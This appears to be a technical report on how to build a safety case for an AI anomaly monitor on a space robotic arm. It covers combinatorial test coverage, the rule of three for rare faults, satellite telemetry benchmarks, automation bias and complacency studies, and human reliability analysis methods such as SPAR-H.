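Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. As the number of conditions grows, the share of combinations that need testing shrinks quickly. Ten conditions that each have two values give 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair. However, the tests can miss a problem that needs three conditions at once. In this example, no test has a fast arm with a heavy load and a cold joint.

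Gasperski and colleagues cite research showing that, in conventional software, values of t up to 6 are enough to find about 99% of defects. That result may not carry over to machine learning. A conventional program with a faulty rule for heavy loads in the cold will usually fail whenever that rule applies, so one test can expose it. A trained model can judge one such recording correctly and the next one wrongly. The study therefore asks whether the method can distinguish good models from poor ones at all, and in September 2025 that experiment was still in progress. The preliminary results are averages over several high-quality models, on part of the range of conditions in which the arm operates:

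| t | Test cases | Passed | Sensitivity (recall) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 441 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,384 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 3,970 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 50% |

Gasperski and colleagues observe that higher values of t begin to reveal weaknesses in the models. This may be only because higher values of t produce larger test sets. A model that misses 3.3% of anomalies has about an even chance of catching 21 in a row (0.967²¹ ≈ 0.49), so the perfect score at t = 1 is weak evidence that the models handle single conditions better than combinations. A comparison with random test sets of the same sizes would help settle this.

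The 96.7% sensitivity also does not estimate recall in service, because the test set does not reflect how common each combination is in service. If most of the missed anomalies involve a cold joint, and the arm usually works with cold joints, recall in service will be lower than 96.7%. The team therefore needs to know which anomalies the monitor missed.

### What the specificity figures can mean

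The models passed all 21 tests at t = 1, so they raised no false alarms, which would have counted as failures. A specificity of 0% would normally mean that they raised an alarm in every normal case, so this set must have contained no normal cases. The 0% is presumably what a spreadsheet or program printed for zero divided by zero.

The slides do not give the number of normal cases in the other sets, but the remaining figures limit it, because

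tests passed = sensitivity × anomalous cases + specificity × normal cases

At t = 4, the models passed 3,834.4 tests on average. If ten of the 3,970 cases were normal, the formula gives 0.967 × 3,960 + 0.5 × 10 = 3,834.3, which almost matches that average. Allowing for rounding, any number from 6 to 14 fits. The same calculation gives one or two normal cases at t = 3 and at most one at t = 2.

The 50% specificity therefore depends on only a few cases. Even if there were 14 and a model judged seven of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity would run from about 23% to 77%. These results are too imprecise to show whether the false-alarm rate is high or low.

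They also make the share of tests passed misleading. A monitor that always raised an alarm would pass at least 99.6% of the tests at t = 4, well above the share passed by the study's high-quality models. The shortage of normal cases probably arises because several conditions describe faults, and a case is normal only when all of those faults are absent. If so, the team could fix it by building a second set from healthy conditions alone, with different loads, speeds and temperatures.

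### The shortage of real anomalies

Tests on generated cases do not show whether the monitor would recognise a real fault, and real faults are scarce. The team can estimate how many it would need with the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is more than 30. To support the claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of anomalies, the monitor would need to detect all of about 300 anomalies.

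The rule follows from the chance that the monitor catches every test anomaly by luck. If it misses a share p of anomalies, it catches n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that probability falls to 5% when n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298. The 3 in the rule comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3. If the monitor misses one anomaly during the test, the required number rises to about 473.

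The anomalies have to be independent. Three hundred recordings of one bearing as it wears out, or 300 noisy copies of one recording, are closer to a single anomaly. The team also has to apply the rule to each type of anomaly separately, since good results on bearings don't show that the monitor can detect slipping brakes. If the records contain only five slipping brakes and the monitor catches all five, the team can use the exact formula to claim only that the miss rate for slipping brakes is at most 45%.

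Few spacecraft operators have close to 300 anomalies. In *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues assembled what they call the biggest dataset of its kind, with 157 anomalies of all types from three missions and 25.5 years of operation. At that rate, collecting 300 would take about 49 years. The team had picked these missions because they included anomalies that were hard to detect with simple limits.

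An upper limit is also awkward to use in the risk formula. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic, and that comparisons become incoherent when analysts use the rule for one option and a different method for the other. For the arm, entering an upper limit for the AI's misses and an average for the operators' misses could make the AI look worse even if the two were equally good. The case should use the same kind of estimate for both and show the upper limits separately.

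### Results on satellite telemetry

Kotowski and colleagues' dataset has become a common test for anomaly detection in space. They adapted and tested eight algorithms and concluded that widely used algorithms are not yet suitable for effective deployment. One difficulty is that the dataset includes 716 "rare nominal events", which are unusual but harmless. A program that has learned only what is usual will tend to report them as anomalies. The arm would have similar events, such as the first use of a new tool.

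Newer methods do better but still miss many events. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, retrain their system every month on the previous month's telemetry, without any labelled faults. On one mission it found 41% of the events and flagged 2.3% of normal data. On another it found 62% and flagged 19.9%, which is about 12 minutes in every hour of normal operation. Those 12 minutes could be one long false alarm or dozens of short ones, so the figure does not give a rate of false alarms per session. They also chose a method for each mission after a statistical analysis of its complete record. They say the analysis was only descriptive, but a new mission would have no such record.

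Results on one spacecraft are a poor guide to results on another. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with all channels, the graph attention network found about 62% of anomalies on both missions, but about one in six of its reports was false on the first mission and about six in seven were false on the second. Their tables need some caution because one row of results for a different method appears under both missions, probably through a copying error. Operators could therefore see very different proportions of false alarms on two missions with the same recall, and the arm's team cannot rely on a false-alarm rate measured on satellites.

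The benchmark's scoring also suits satellites better than an arm near astronauts. Nguyen and colleagues count an anomaly as found if the alarm overlaps with it at any point. An alarm nine minutes after a motor starts to overheat would therefore count as a success, although the operator would have no time left to stop the arm. The main score, F₀.₅, gives more weight to avoiding false reports than to finding anomalies, because false reports waste engineers' time. That priority is sensible when a missed fault might lose some data, but harder to defend when it might kill someone. Alcarria and colleagues merge alarms less than six hours apart into one. This spares satellite engineers repeated messages, but on the arm it could combine a false alarm with a real one from a different joint. Tests of the arm's monitor should count a detection only if it leaves the operator enough time to act.

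The arm study's sensitivity of 96.7% is much higher than 41% or 62%, but its cases came from a test generator, while the satellite anomalies came from real operations. The team therefore has reason to expect lower recall in service until it has tried the monitor on recorded faults from real arms. False alarms are much easier to measure because normal telemetry is plentiful. The team can run the monitor during ordinary sessions with its output hidden from the operators and count how often it would have interrupted them. By the rule of three, 300 independent sessions without a false alarm would support a claim that fewer than 1% of sessions have one. If operators or the fixed rules detect a real anomaly during those sessions, the team can also check whether and how soon the monitor reported it.

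## How operators respond to an automated monitor

An operator is a safeguard against anomalies and also a possible source of harm. The AI monitor affects both roles because it changes what the operator checks, believes and does.

The human part of the risk is hard to measure because operators may work differently once they have a monitor. A bearing wears out at the same rate with or without monitoring software, so a team can measure how often bearings fail and use that figure in both cases. But if operators who review telemetry by hand overlook 30% of slipping brakes, the team still doesn't know how many they will overlook after a year of working with a monitor that usually detects the problem first. The figure may change again when engineers release a version with more or fewer false alarms.

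Four effects could make operators perform worse, and each raises a different part of the risk formula. Here, u is the chance that an anomaly goes unmitigated, and h is the chance that the operator does something harmful when no anomaly is involved.

| Effect | What the operator does | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Checks less because the monitor is silent | u, for anomalies the monitor misses |
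| Automation bias | Follows wrong advice | h, after a false alarm; u, if the monitor names the wrong fault |
| Loss of response to alarms | Ignores a true alarm or reacts late | u, for anomalies the monitor reports |
| Loss of skill | Reviews telemetry or handles the arm less well than before | u, mainly for anomalies the monitor misses; h, on any occasion |

Researchers often use "automation bias" more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to over-reliance in general, which includes overlooking problems the automation fails to flag. The narrower meaning is more useful for the arm, because getting operators to check more when the monitor is silent requires different measures from getting them to doubt its alarms.

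### When the monitor stays silent

Some of the most worrying evidence on complacency comes from breast cancer screening. A computer aid marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. A cancer the aid fails to mark is similar to an anomaly the arm's monitor misses.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 professional readers 60 cases to judge with the aid, half of them cancers. They chose cancers that the aid handled badly. It left nine of the 30 unmarked and marked only the wrong places on another eleven. The readers recalled just 52% of the cancers. Because this was so low, the team recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the aid, and they recalled 68%.

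| Cancers | Recalled with the aid | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers with the aid recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

The team did not assign readers to the two groups at random, since it planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Seniority probably doesn't explain the gap, because the group with the aid had more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19). But the group with the aid also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that readers in this group may have been less willing to recall patients in general.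 That could explain much of the gap, though the gap was widest for unmarked cancers, where the absence of a mark would matter most.

The readers also had little chance to adjust to the aid's higher miss rate. All 20 had used the aid in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that this set was different. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found it more useful than before because it made fewer distracting marks. An operator of the arm would have the same difficulty, because nothing on the display would indicate a missed anomaly.

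Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have seen something suspicious and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. A rule that the arm's operators must look at every joint would help with careless searching, but it would not help when an operator notices a strange current and dismisses it because the AI has not reported it.

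Operators can also reasonably take some comfort from a monitor's silence. If one session in 100 contains an anomaly and the monitor catches 90% of them, only about one silent session in 1,000 contains an anomaly, so an operator who believes that a silent session is probably fine is right. But the safety case may depend on the same operator finding the anomaly in that one session.

The earlier trial had a stronger design, because 50 readers judged the same 180 cases both with and without the aid. The original analysis found no significant effect on average. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial's 60 cancer cases, accounting for the difficulty of each cancer and how well each reader did without the aid. The aid raised the 44 less discriminating readers' chance of recalling one of the 45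 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six best readers' chance of recalling one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points.

The second figure comes from only six readers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The analysis was also exploratory, and the team decided how to separate good readers from less good ones, and easy cancers from hard ones, after seeing the data. Anyone testing the arm's monitor should still look for this result, because the best operators are the most likely to catch what the AI misses, and a trial that reports only an average could hide a decline in their work.

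Like flight controllers, mammogram readers are trained professionals doing a version of their real job. But unlike the readers, who judge still images alone, controllers watch a changing system, often with colleagues and with fixed rules running alongside the AI. A colleague is a useful safeguard, but less useful if the same lack of alerts on the display reassures both people.

### Following wrong advice

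Experts can abandon a correct judgement after seeing an AI's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in 38.

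The paper found automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate is probably too low for the arm, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. A safety team needs the rate among cases where the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct answer, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. If operators react the same way, time pressure would not make them more likely to believe a false alarm, but it might make them respond to it more violently, which would raise severity rather than h. The evidence for this is weak because the analysis is only descriptive.

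Training may make people less likely to follow incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets did not seem any readier than the public to accept correct advice. For operators, that would mean fewer harmful responses to false alarms but no better responses to true ones.

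Other studies suggest that effort and motivation affect how people respond to automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct an error labelled as coming from an AI when the correction took extra work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

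This is a good reason not to apply the public's 9% to flight controllers. They know the equipment and are responsible for what happens to it, and in the 2015 ammonia incident they looked for other signs of a leak instead of trusting the alarm. Even when a controller believes a false alarm, nobody gets hurt unless the controller then chooses a dangerous response, so h should be lower than the rate at which controllers believe false alarms. But expertise doesn't protect operators completely, as the pathologists' 38 reversals show.

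### False alarms and misses

Engineers can usually make a monitor more sensitive, which causes more false alarms, or less sensitive, which causes more misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested which error harms the operator's performance more. They call an operator's response to an alarm "compliance" and the operator's behaviour while it is silent "reliance". If the two were independent, false alarms would weaken only compliance and misses only reliance.

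Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for system failures, which occurred in half of the 30-second trials. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm reported every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

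| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time when the alarm had sounded | n/a | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Failures found | Not given | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Healthy trials reported as failures | Not given | 7% | 30% | 18% |

The last two rows are calculated from how often the students agreed with the alarm. They show that false alarms did little to stop students from eventually finding real failures. However, the students took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they reported many failures that did not exist. An extra 1.3 seconds could matter for a slipping brake, though hardly for an overheating motor. The false reports raise a concern about h, because a false report on the arm could lead to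 a needless manoeuvre.

False alarms also weakened reliance. When the alarm was silent, students who expected false alarms followed the target less accurately than those with a perfect alarm, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had tracked pilots' eyes as they flew simulated drones with a similar monitor in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks. An operator of the arm who distrusts the monitor might likewise catch more of the anomalies it misses, but spend less time watching where the arm is going.

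Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses overall. The effect on response times probably has the same direction for flight controllers, since checking a doubtful alarm takes time, but the sizes of the effects may differ. The groups had about eight students each, the main session lasted 40 minutes, and a coloured flash after every trial showed the students whether they had been right. Controllers rarely get such prompt feedback. They would also have more reason to doubt an alarm, because about 95% of the alarms that operators of the arm face might be false, compared with 44% in the study's false-alarm group.

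The experiment also compares 32 false alarms with 32 misses, whereas an engineer who made the arm's monitor less sensitive might remove dozens of false alarms for each additional miss, because healthy sessions are so common. That favours fewer alarms, but a missed brake failure could kill someone, while a student in the experiment who missed a failure risked only a smaller bonus.

Real control rooms can also produce many alarms at once. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87 of them. One group saw every alarm. A second had the less important alarms filtered out. A third had this filtering and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

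In a scenario with a flood of alarms, the group with filtering made significantly fewer errors than the group without it (p = 0.034). In the two simpler scenarios, the groups did not differ in errors. The AI helped people react and recover faster in the simpler scenarios, but it did not significantly reduce errors or consequences in the alarm flood.

With only about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. It also made dozens of comparisons, so a single p-value of 0.034 is weak evidence for filtering. The scenarios don't test what happens when the AI gives wrong advice. The study resembles the arm more closely than the joystick experiment does, because participants had to diagnose a fault and control a physical process, but most had never worked in a control room. The most useful lesson is that a team shouldn't assume an AI that helps with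 a routine fault will also help in an emergency with several alarms at once.

### Loss of skill

The joystick and control-room experiments were too short to show whether people lose skills they stop using. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. It compares colonoscopies that the same doctors performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

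The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods, so the study does not prove that AI caused the decline. The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because the doctors were experienced and the decline appeared within months.

For the arm, a decline in skill would matter most when the monitor misses an anomaly or is out of service, since operators then depend on manual review. It could also make them less skilled at handling a fault that the AI correctly reports, if a quieter job gives them less practice. Flight controllers rehearse emergencies in simulators, which should help, but rehearsing the response to a known fault differs from practising how to spot a subtle one in hours of ordinary telemetry.

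Skill loss is also easy to confuse with complacency. An operator who overlooks an anomaly while the AI is running may have stopped looking, or may no longer know what to look for. Testers can distinguish the two causes by switching the AI off and telling the operator that it is off. A complacent operator should return to careful checking and find the anomaly, while one who has lost the skill will still miss it.

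### When a better system is harder to supervise

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads rely on a human supervisor to take over when the car makes a mistake. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, outline a safety case for this arrangement. It has to show three things:

- The supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time.
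- The supervisor manages failures adequately.
- The number and type of failures are compatible with effective human supervision.

The last claim is unusual, because engineers normally assume that fewer failures are always better. Koopman and Osyk point out that the total risk includes the rate at which the car fails multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with it. These rates are not independent. A supervisor who has to intervene every few minutes stays alert, but one who has not had to intervene for weeks may not be watching. Some invented figures show what can happen as the car improves:

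| Car's failures per 1,000 hours | Share the supervisor fails to deal with | Unmitigated failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

When the car's failures fall from 100 to 20, the number of failures that nobody handles doubles. The most dangerous period is the middle, when failures are too rare to keep the supervisor alert but still common enough to cause accidents. A company that relaxed its rules for supervisors at that point because the car had improved would be making a serious mistake.

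The same reasoning applies to anomalies that the arm's monitor misses. Suppose the monitor misses ten anomalies in 100, and attentive operators fail to deal with two of those ten. Engineers then improve the monitor so that it misses only five. If operators now check less and fail on three of the five, the improvement has increased this part of the risk. But if operators had already been failing on six of the ten, the improvement would reduce this part of the risk even if they caught none of the remaining five. Complacency can therefore do the most harm in teams with attentive operators, which fits the finding about the best mammogram readers.

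A self-driving car that fails may steer into danger, while the arm's monitor can only fail to report a danger that already exists. This makes the arm safer, since most of the time there is nothing to miss. However, a safety driver can see the car drifting out of its lane, whereas an operator can't see the monitor failing to raise an alarm. With one anomaly in 100 sessions and a recall of 90%, the monitor would miss one anomaly in 1,000 sessions. An operator could work for years without seeing it fail, and might reasonably conclude that it never does.

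The arm's safety case should therefore include a version of the third claim, that operators can still supervise a monitor that fails this rarely. High recall is not evidence for that claim, so the team needs to measure how operators behave when the monitor raises no alert, and repeat the measurement whenever the monitor improves.

### Training and warnings

Training is the easiest countermeasure to adopt, but the evidence for it is mixed. The cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, but they differed from the public in age, education and how they were selected, so training may not be the reason. Warnings seem to work only if they are strong enough. In experiments on computer-aided searches for cancer, a mild message that the aid could be wrong had no effect, while a stronger one reduced over-reliance.

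Training should cover the monitor's misses as well as its false alarms. Before the original mammography trial, the organisers showed readers examples of inappropriate marks, which teach people to doubt a mark but not the absence of one. In the joystick experiment, the students whose alarm missed most failures knew this in advance, and they overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. That is encouraging, but these students also saw the alarm fail constantly. A trainee who hears once that the arm's monitor can miss a slipping brake may forget this after 500 quiet sessions.

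### Alarm thresholds

The joystick experiment supports reducing false alarms, and the control-room study gives some support to filtering out minor alarms. Both measures make the display quieter, which may encourage complacency. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a study of clinicians using an AI that withheld its advice when it was unsure. According to the paper's full title, this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives.

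Setting a different alarm threshold for each fault makes sense for the arm. The monitor can wait for stronger evidence of a worn bearing, but an early alarm about a slipping brake may be worth several false ones. The team could also show uncertain findings in a list that the operator reads between manoeuvres, which would report them without interrupting the operator. Laboratory participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each one was valid, so every alarm should also link to the telemetry behind it.

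### Recording the operator's judgement first

Operators who write down their judgement before seeing the AI's answer can't base it on that answer. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that engineers who use AI to find hazards should work in this order. Engineers who see the AI's list first may think only in its categories, and may spend most of their time checking what it found instead of looking for what it left out. Working alone first avoids both problems, but Siddique expects that people will still doubt their own findings when the AI does not confirm them.

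The pathologists' 38 reversals are consistent with this, because those experts had given their own estimates first and still abandoned correct ones. Telling people to look first may help even less. The organisers of the mammography trial told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the aid's marks. The readers in the later study had the same instructions and did much worse with the aid. Neither study compared people who recorded a judgement with people who did not, so the benefit of recording one first remains plausible but unproven.

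Before a manoeuvre, the operator could mark each joint as healthy or doubtful and only then see the AI's report. Where the two disagreed, a second operator could check the telemetry without knowing which judgement was the AI's. The records would show how often operators changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, which would help the team estimate human error. The daily practice should also slow any loss of skill. This would not work for urgent alarms, such as a slipping brake, because the operator needs to see those immediately.

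### Planted test anomalies

There is only indirect evidence that planting artificial faults in live sessions keeps operators alert. Alberdi and colleagues cite one study in which the prevalence of disease influenced radiologists' judgements, and another in which readers' accuracy on test sets with many cancers was a poor predictor of their accuracy in the clinic. If people adjust to how common problems are, planting more problems should change how hard people look for them.

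To reduce complacency, the team should include planted faults that the monitor is set not to report. If someone reveals these faults afterwards, the operator learns that the system can be faulty even when no alarm sounds. Planted faults that trigger an alarm only give the operator practice at responding to alarms, and may even strengthen the belief that the monitor catches everything.

None of these experiments gives a basis for choosing how often to plant faults. An operator might need one a week or one a month. The students who caught 95% of missed failures were using an alarm that missed four failures in five, but they also reported failures in 18% of healthy trials. Too many planted faults could therefore make operators see problems that aren't there. The team could begin in a simulator, where a needless manoeuvre hurts nobody, and give different groups of operators different rates of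 planted faults. It could then compare how many unreported faults each group finds and how many healthy sessions each group interrupts.

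## Putting a probability on operator error

Calculating safety risk requires an estimate of how often operators fail, such as the chance that nobody acts on a correct alarm in time. Engineers, mostly in the nuclear industry, have spent decades making such estimates, work they call human reliability analysis (HRA). Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, traces HRA to an American reactor safety study of 1975 and says it drew little attention until the accident at Three Mile Island four years later. An analysis produces a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions.

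### From a task to a number

The analyst first defines the task, including what counts as success and by when. For example, the task could be "send a stop command within ten minutes of a correct alarm about a joint", which an observer could check, rather than "respond to the alarm", which is too vague.

The analyst next lists the ways the task can fail. The operator may not notice the alarm, may notice it and not believe it, may think it refers to another joint, or may decide correctly and then send the wrong command. The analyst then takes a nominal probability, a starting figure for that kind of task under ordinary conditions, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time pressure or a confusing display. If the task follows another that the operator could also fail, the analyst finally allows for dependence between the two.

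Idaho National Laboratory developed one of the best-known methods, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2012) points out that the method covers only the calculation and assumes that someone has already identified the failures. If an analyst forgets that operators may disbelieve a true alarm, nothing on the worksheet will show the omission.

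SPAR-H divides a task into diagnosis, which includes all the thinking, and action, which means carrying out the decision. The method's 2005 manual, by Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, sets the nominal error probability at 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action figure is based on error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button. The analyst can adjust both for eight "performance shaping factors": available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the display and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor has several levels, each with a multiplier. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to leave a factor at its nominal level, with a multiplier of 1, unless they have enough information to judge it and it affects performance.

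### A correct alarm and ten minutes to act

Suppose the AI monitor correctly reports a failing joint and the operator has ten minutes to stop the arm. Sending and confirming the command takes two minutes, including a small margin, which leaves eight minutes for diagnosis. Whaley and colleagues recommend setting aside the time for action first and leaving the rest for diagnosis. They also allow no credit for spare diagnosis time unless the analyst has estimated how long the diagnosis takes. Without that estimate, the times for diagnosis and action both count as nominal.

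They give unexpected alarms as an example of high stress, which has a multiplier of 2. The probability of failure is then 0.02 for diagnosis and 0.002 for action. The chance that at least one fails is 0.02 + 0.002 − (0.02 × 0.002), or about 2.2%.

Now suppose that the operator has had months of false alarms. Whaley and colleagues rate an instrument as "missing/misleading" if it has been so unreliable that operators ignore it even when it is right. That level has a multiplier of 50, so the diagnosis figure becomes 0.01 × 2 × 50, which is 1, or certain failure. SPAR-H has a correction for such cases, where M is the product of the multipliers:

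Probability = (nominal × M) ÷ (nominal × (M − 1) + 1)

With M at 100, the result is about 0.5. But another analyst could reasonably argue that the necessary information isn't missing, because the operator can still see the telemetry and the fixed rules. That analyst could rate the display as "poor" instead, which has a multiplier of 10.

| Conditions | Diagnosis | Action | Operator fails to act in time |
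|---|---|---|---|
| All nominal | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.1% |
| High stress | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2.2% |
| High stress, "poor" display | 0.2 | 0.002 | 20% |
| High stress, "missing/misleading" display | 0.5 | 0.002 | 50% |

One judgement about one factor therefore raises the estimate from 2% to 20% or 50%. That judgement concerns the doubt Casey and colleagues raise about the arm, that its operator may become desensitised.

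Complacency is even harder to represent, because none of the eight factors covers trust in automation. The nearest is probably fitness for duty, where Whaley and colleagues mention boredom and note that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. Complacency also matters most when no alarm sounds, and finding a fault without an alarm is a separate task that needs its own estimate.

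Whaley and colleagues suggest never assigning a single error a probability below 1 in 100,000. A man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour, so an error probability that small omits other ways the operator could fail.

### A second operator

A second operator might not catch the first one's mistake, because both read the same display and have sat through the same false alarms. Whatever made the first operator ignore the alarm will probably affect the second. If each failed 2.2% of the time and their failures were independent, both would fail about once in 2,000 alarms, but a team that claimed this rate would probably be understating the risk.

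SPAR-H handles this with formulas from the 1983 handbook for THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). If N is the second operator's ordinary chance of failure, under "high" dependence the chance that the second operator fails after the first has failed is (1 + N) ÷ 2. In this case that is about 51%, so both operators fail about once in 90 alarms. If the team had assumed independence, it would have understated the risk by a factor of more than 20.

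### Doing the wrong thing

An operator makes an error of omission by not doing something the task requires, such as acting on a correct alarm. An error of commission is an action that makes matters worse, such as braking a healthy arm so hard that it injures an astronaut. In the risk formula, omissions mostly raise u, the chance that an anomaly goes unmitigated, and commissions account for most of h, the chance of a harmful action when no anomaly is involved.

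Omissions are fairly easy to list, because each step in a procedure is one the operator could leave out. But no procedure lists everything an operator might do instead, and most of the possible wrong commands are ones nobody would send. The analyst has to work out what the operator might believe and which commands would then look sensible. For a false alarm about a slipping brake, these could include an emergency stop, a quick return to the resting position, or putting down the load. ATHEANA, another NRC method, has analysts search for situations that depart from the expected one and could mislead a crew. It then relies on experts' judgement for the probabilities.

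Such errors are also harder to quantify, because the operator often acts deliberately and can even be following the rules. A nominal rate for pressing the wrong button is little help in estimating how likely they are. In the simulator experiments behind *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014), 14 crews had to cool a reactor after a leak. Four of them released steam at the maximum rate, as their procedure instructed, when the pressure difference was too large for this. An automatic system then shut off the steam lines, and three of the four crews did not immediately realise what had happened.

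An analyst can estimate h by breaking it into parts. Suppose, using invented figures, that operators believe 30% of false alarms about the brake, that 5% of those who believe one respond with a violent stop, and that an astronaut is on the arm 2% of the time. Then h is 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 3 in 10,000. This is clearer than a single guess, because mission plans can show how often an astronaut will be on the arm. But if each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, h could be anywhere from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 120.

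### Comparing predictions with real crews

The International Study tested how well these methods predict what crews do. Thirteen teams of analysts, using a variety of methods, predicted how likely crews of licensed operators were to fail at each task in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator at Halden, Norway. The study was blind, so the crews did not know the scenarios in advance, the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they learned how the crews had done.

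There were two kinds of emergency, a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, each in a basic and a complex version. In the complex version of the water emergency, the crews were supposed to start last-resort cooling when the water in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the three gauges were faulty and would never show a level that low, and seven of ten crews started the cooling too late.

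Only one of the three successful crews worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and high pressure was another reason to start the cooling. One of them had started safety injection outside the procedure, and the other had mishandled a step. The study counted both as successes but calls them spurious. In one of the crews that failed, the operators suspected the gauges but their supervisor disagreed.

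The analysts' predictions for the same task varied widely, even though all the teams had detailed descriptions and strict definitions. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a gap of "close to three digits" between calculated and experimental results, presumably a factor of nearly 1,000. Some predicted error probabilities were much too low for the hardest tasks. Several teams correctly identified what would make a task difficult but did not raise their probability enough to match.

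The teams made the opposite mistake with dependence. Most of them assumed that a crew that missed the first deadline for starting the last-resort cooling would probably also miss the second, for starting it before the reactor core was damaged. In fact, every crew that missed the first deadline met the second. By then the faulty gauges were showing flat lines, which were easier to recognise as wrong. For the arm, this means that a second operator with the same display may add little protection compared with a new piece of evidence, such as a fixed-rule alarm five minutes later.

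Nearly every team in the International Study used a different method, so the NRC could not tell how much of the spread came from the methods and how much from the people using them. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up that addressed this. At least two of the nine teams used each of the four main methods. The teams visited an American plant, watched a crew train and interviewed the trainers, then predicted how four crews would perform in the plant's simulator.

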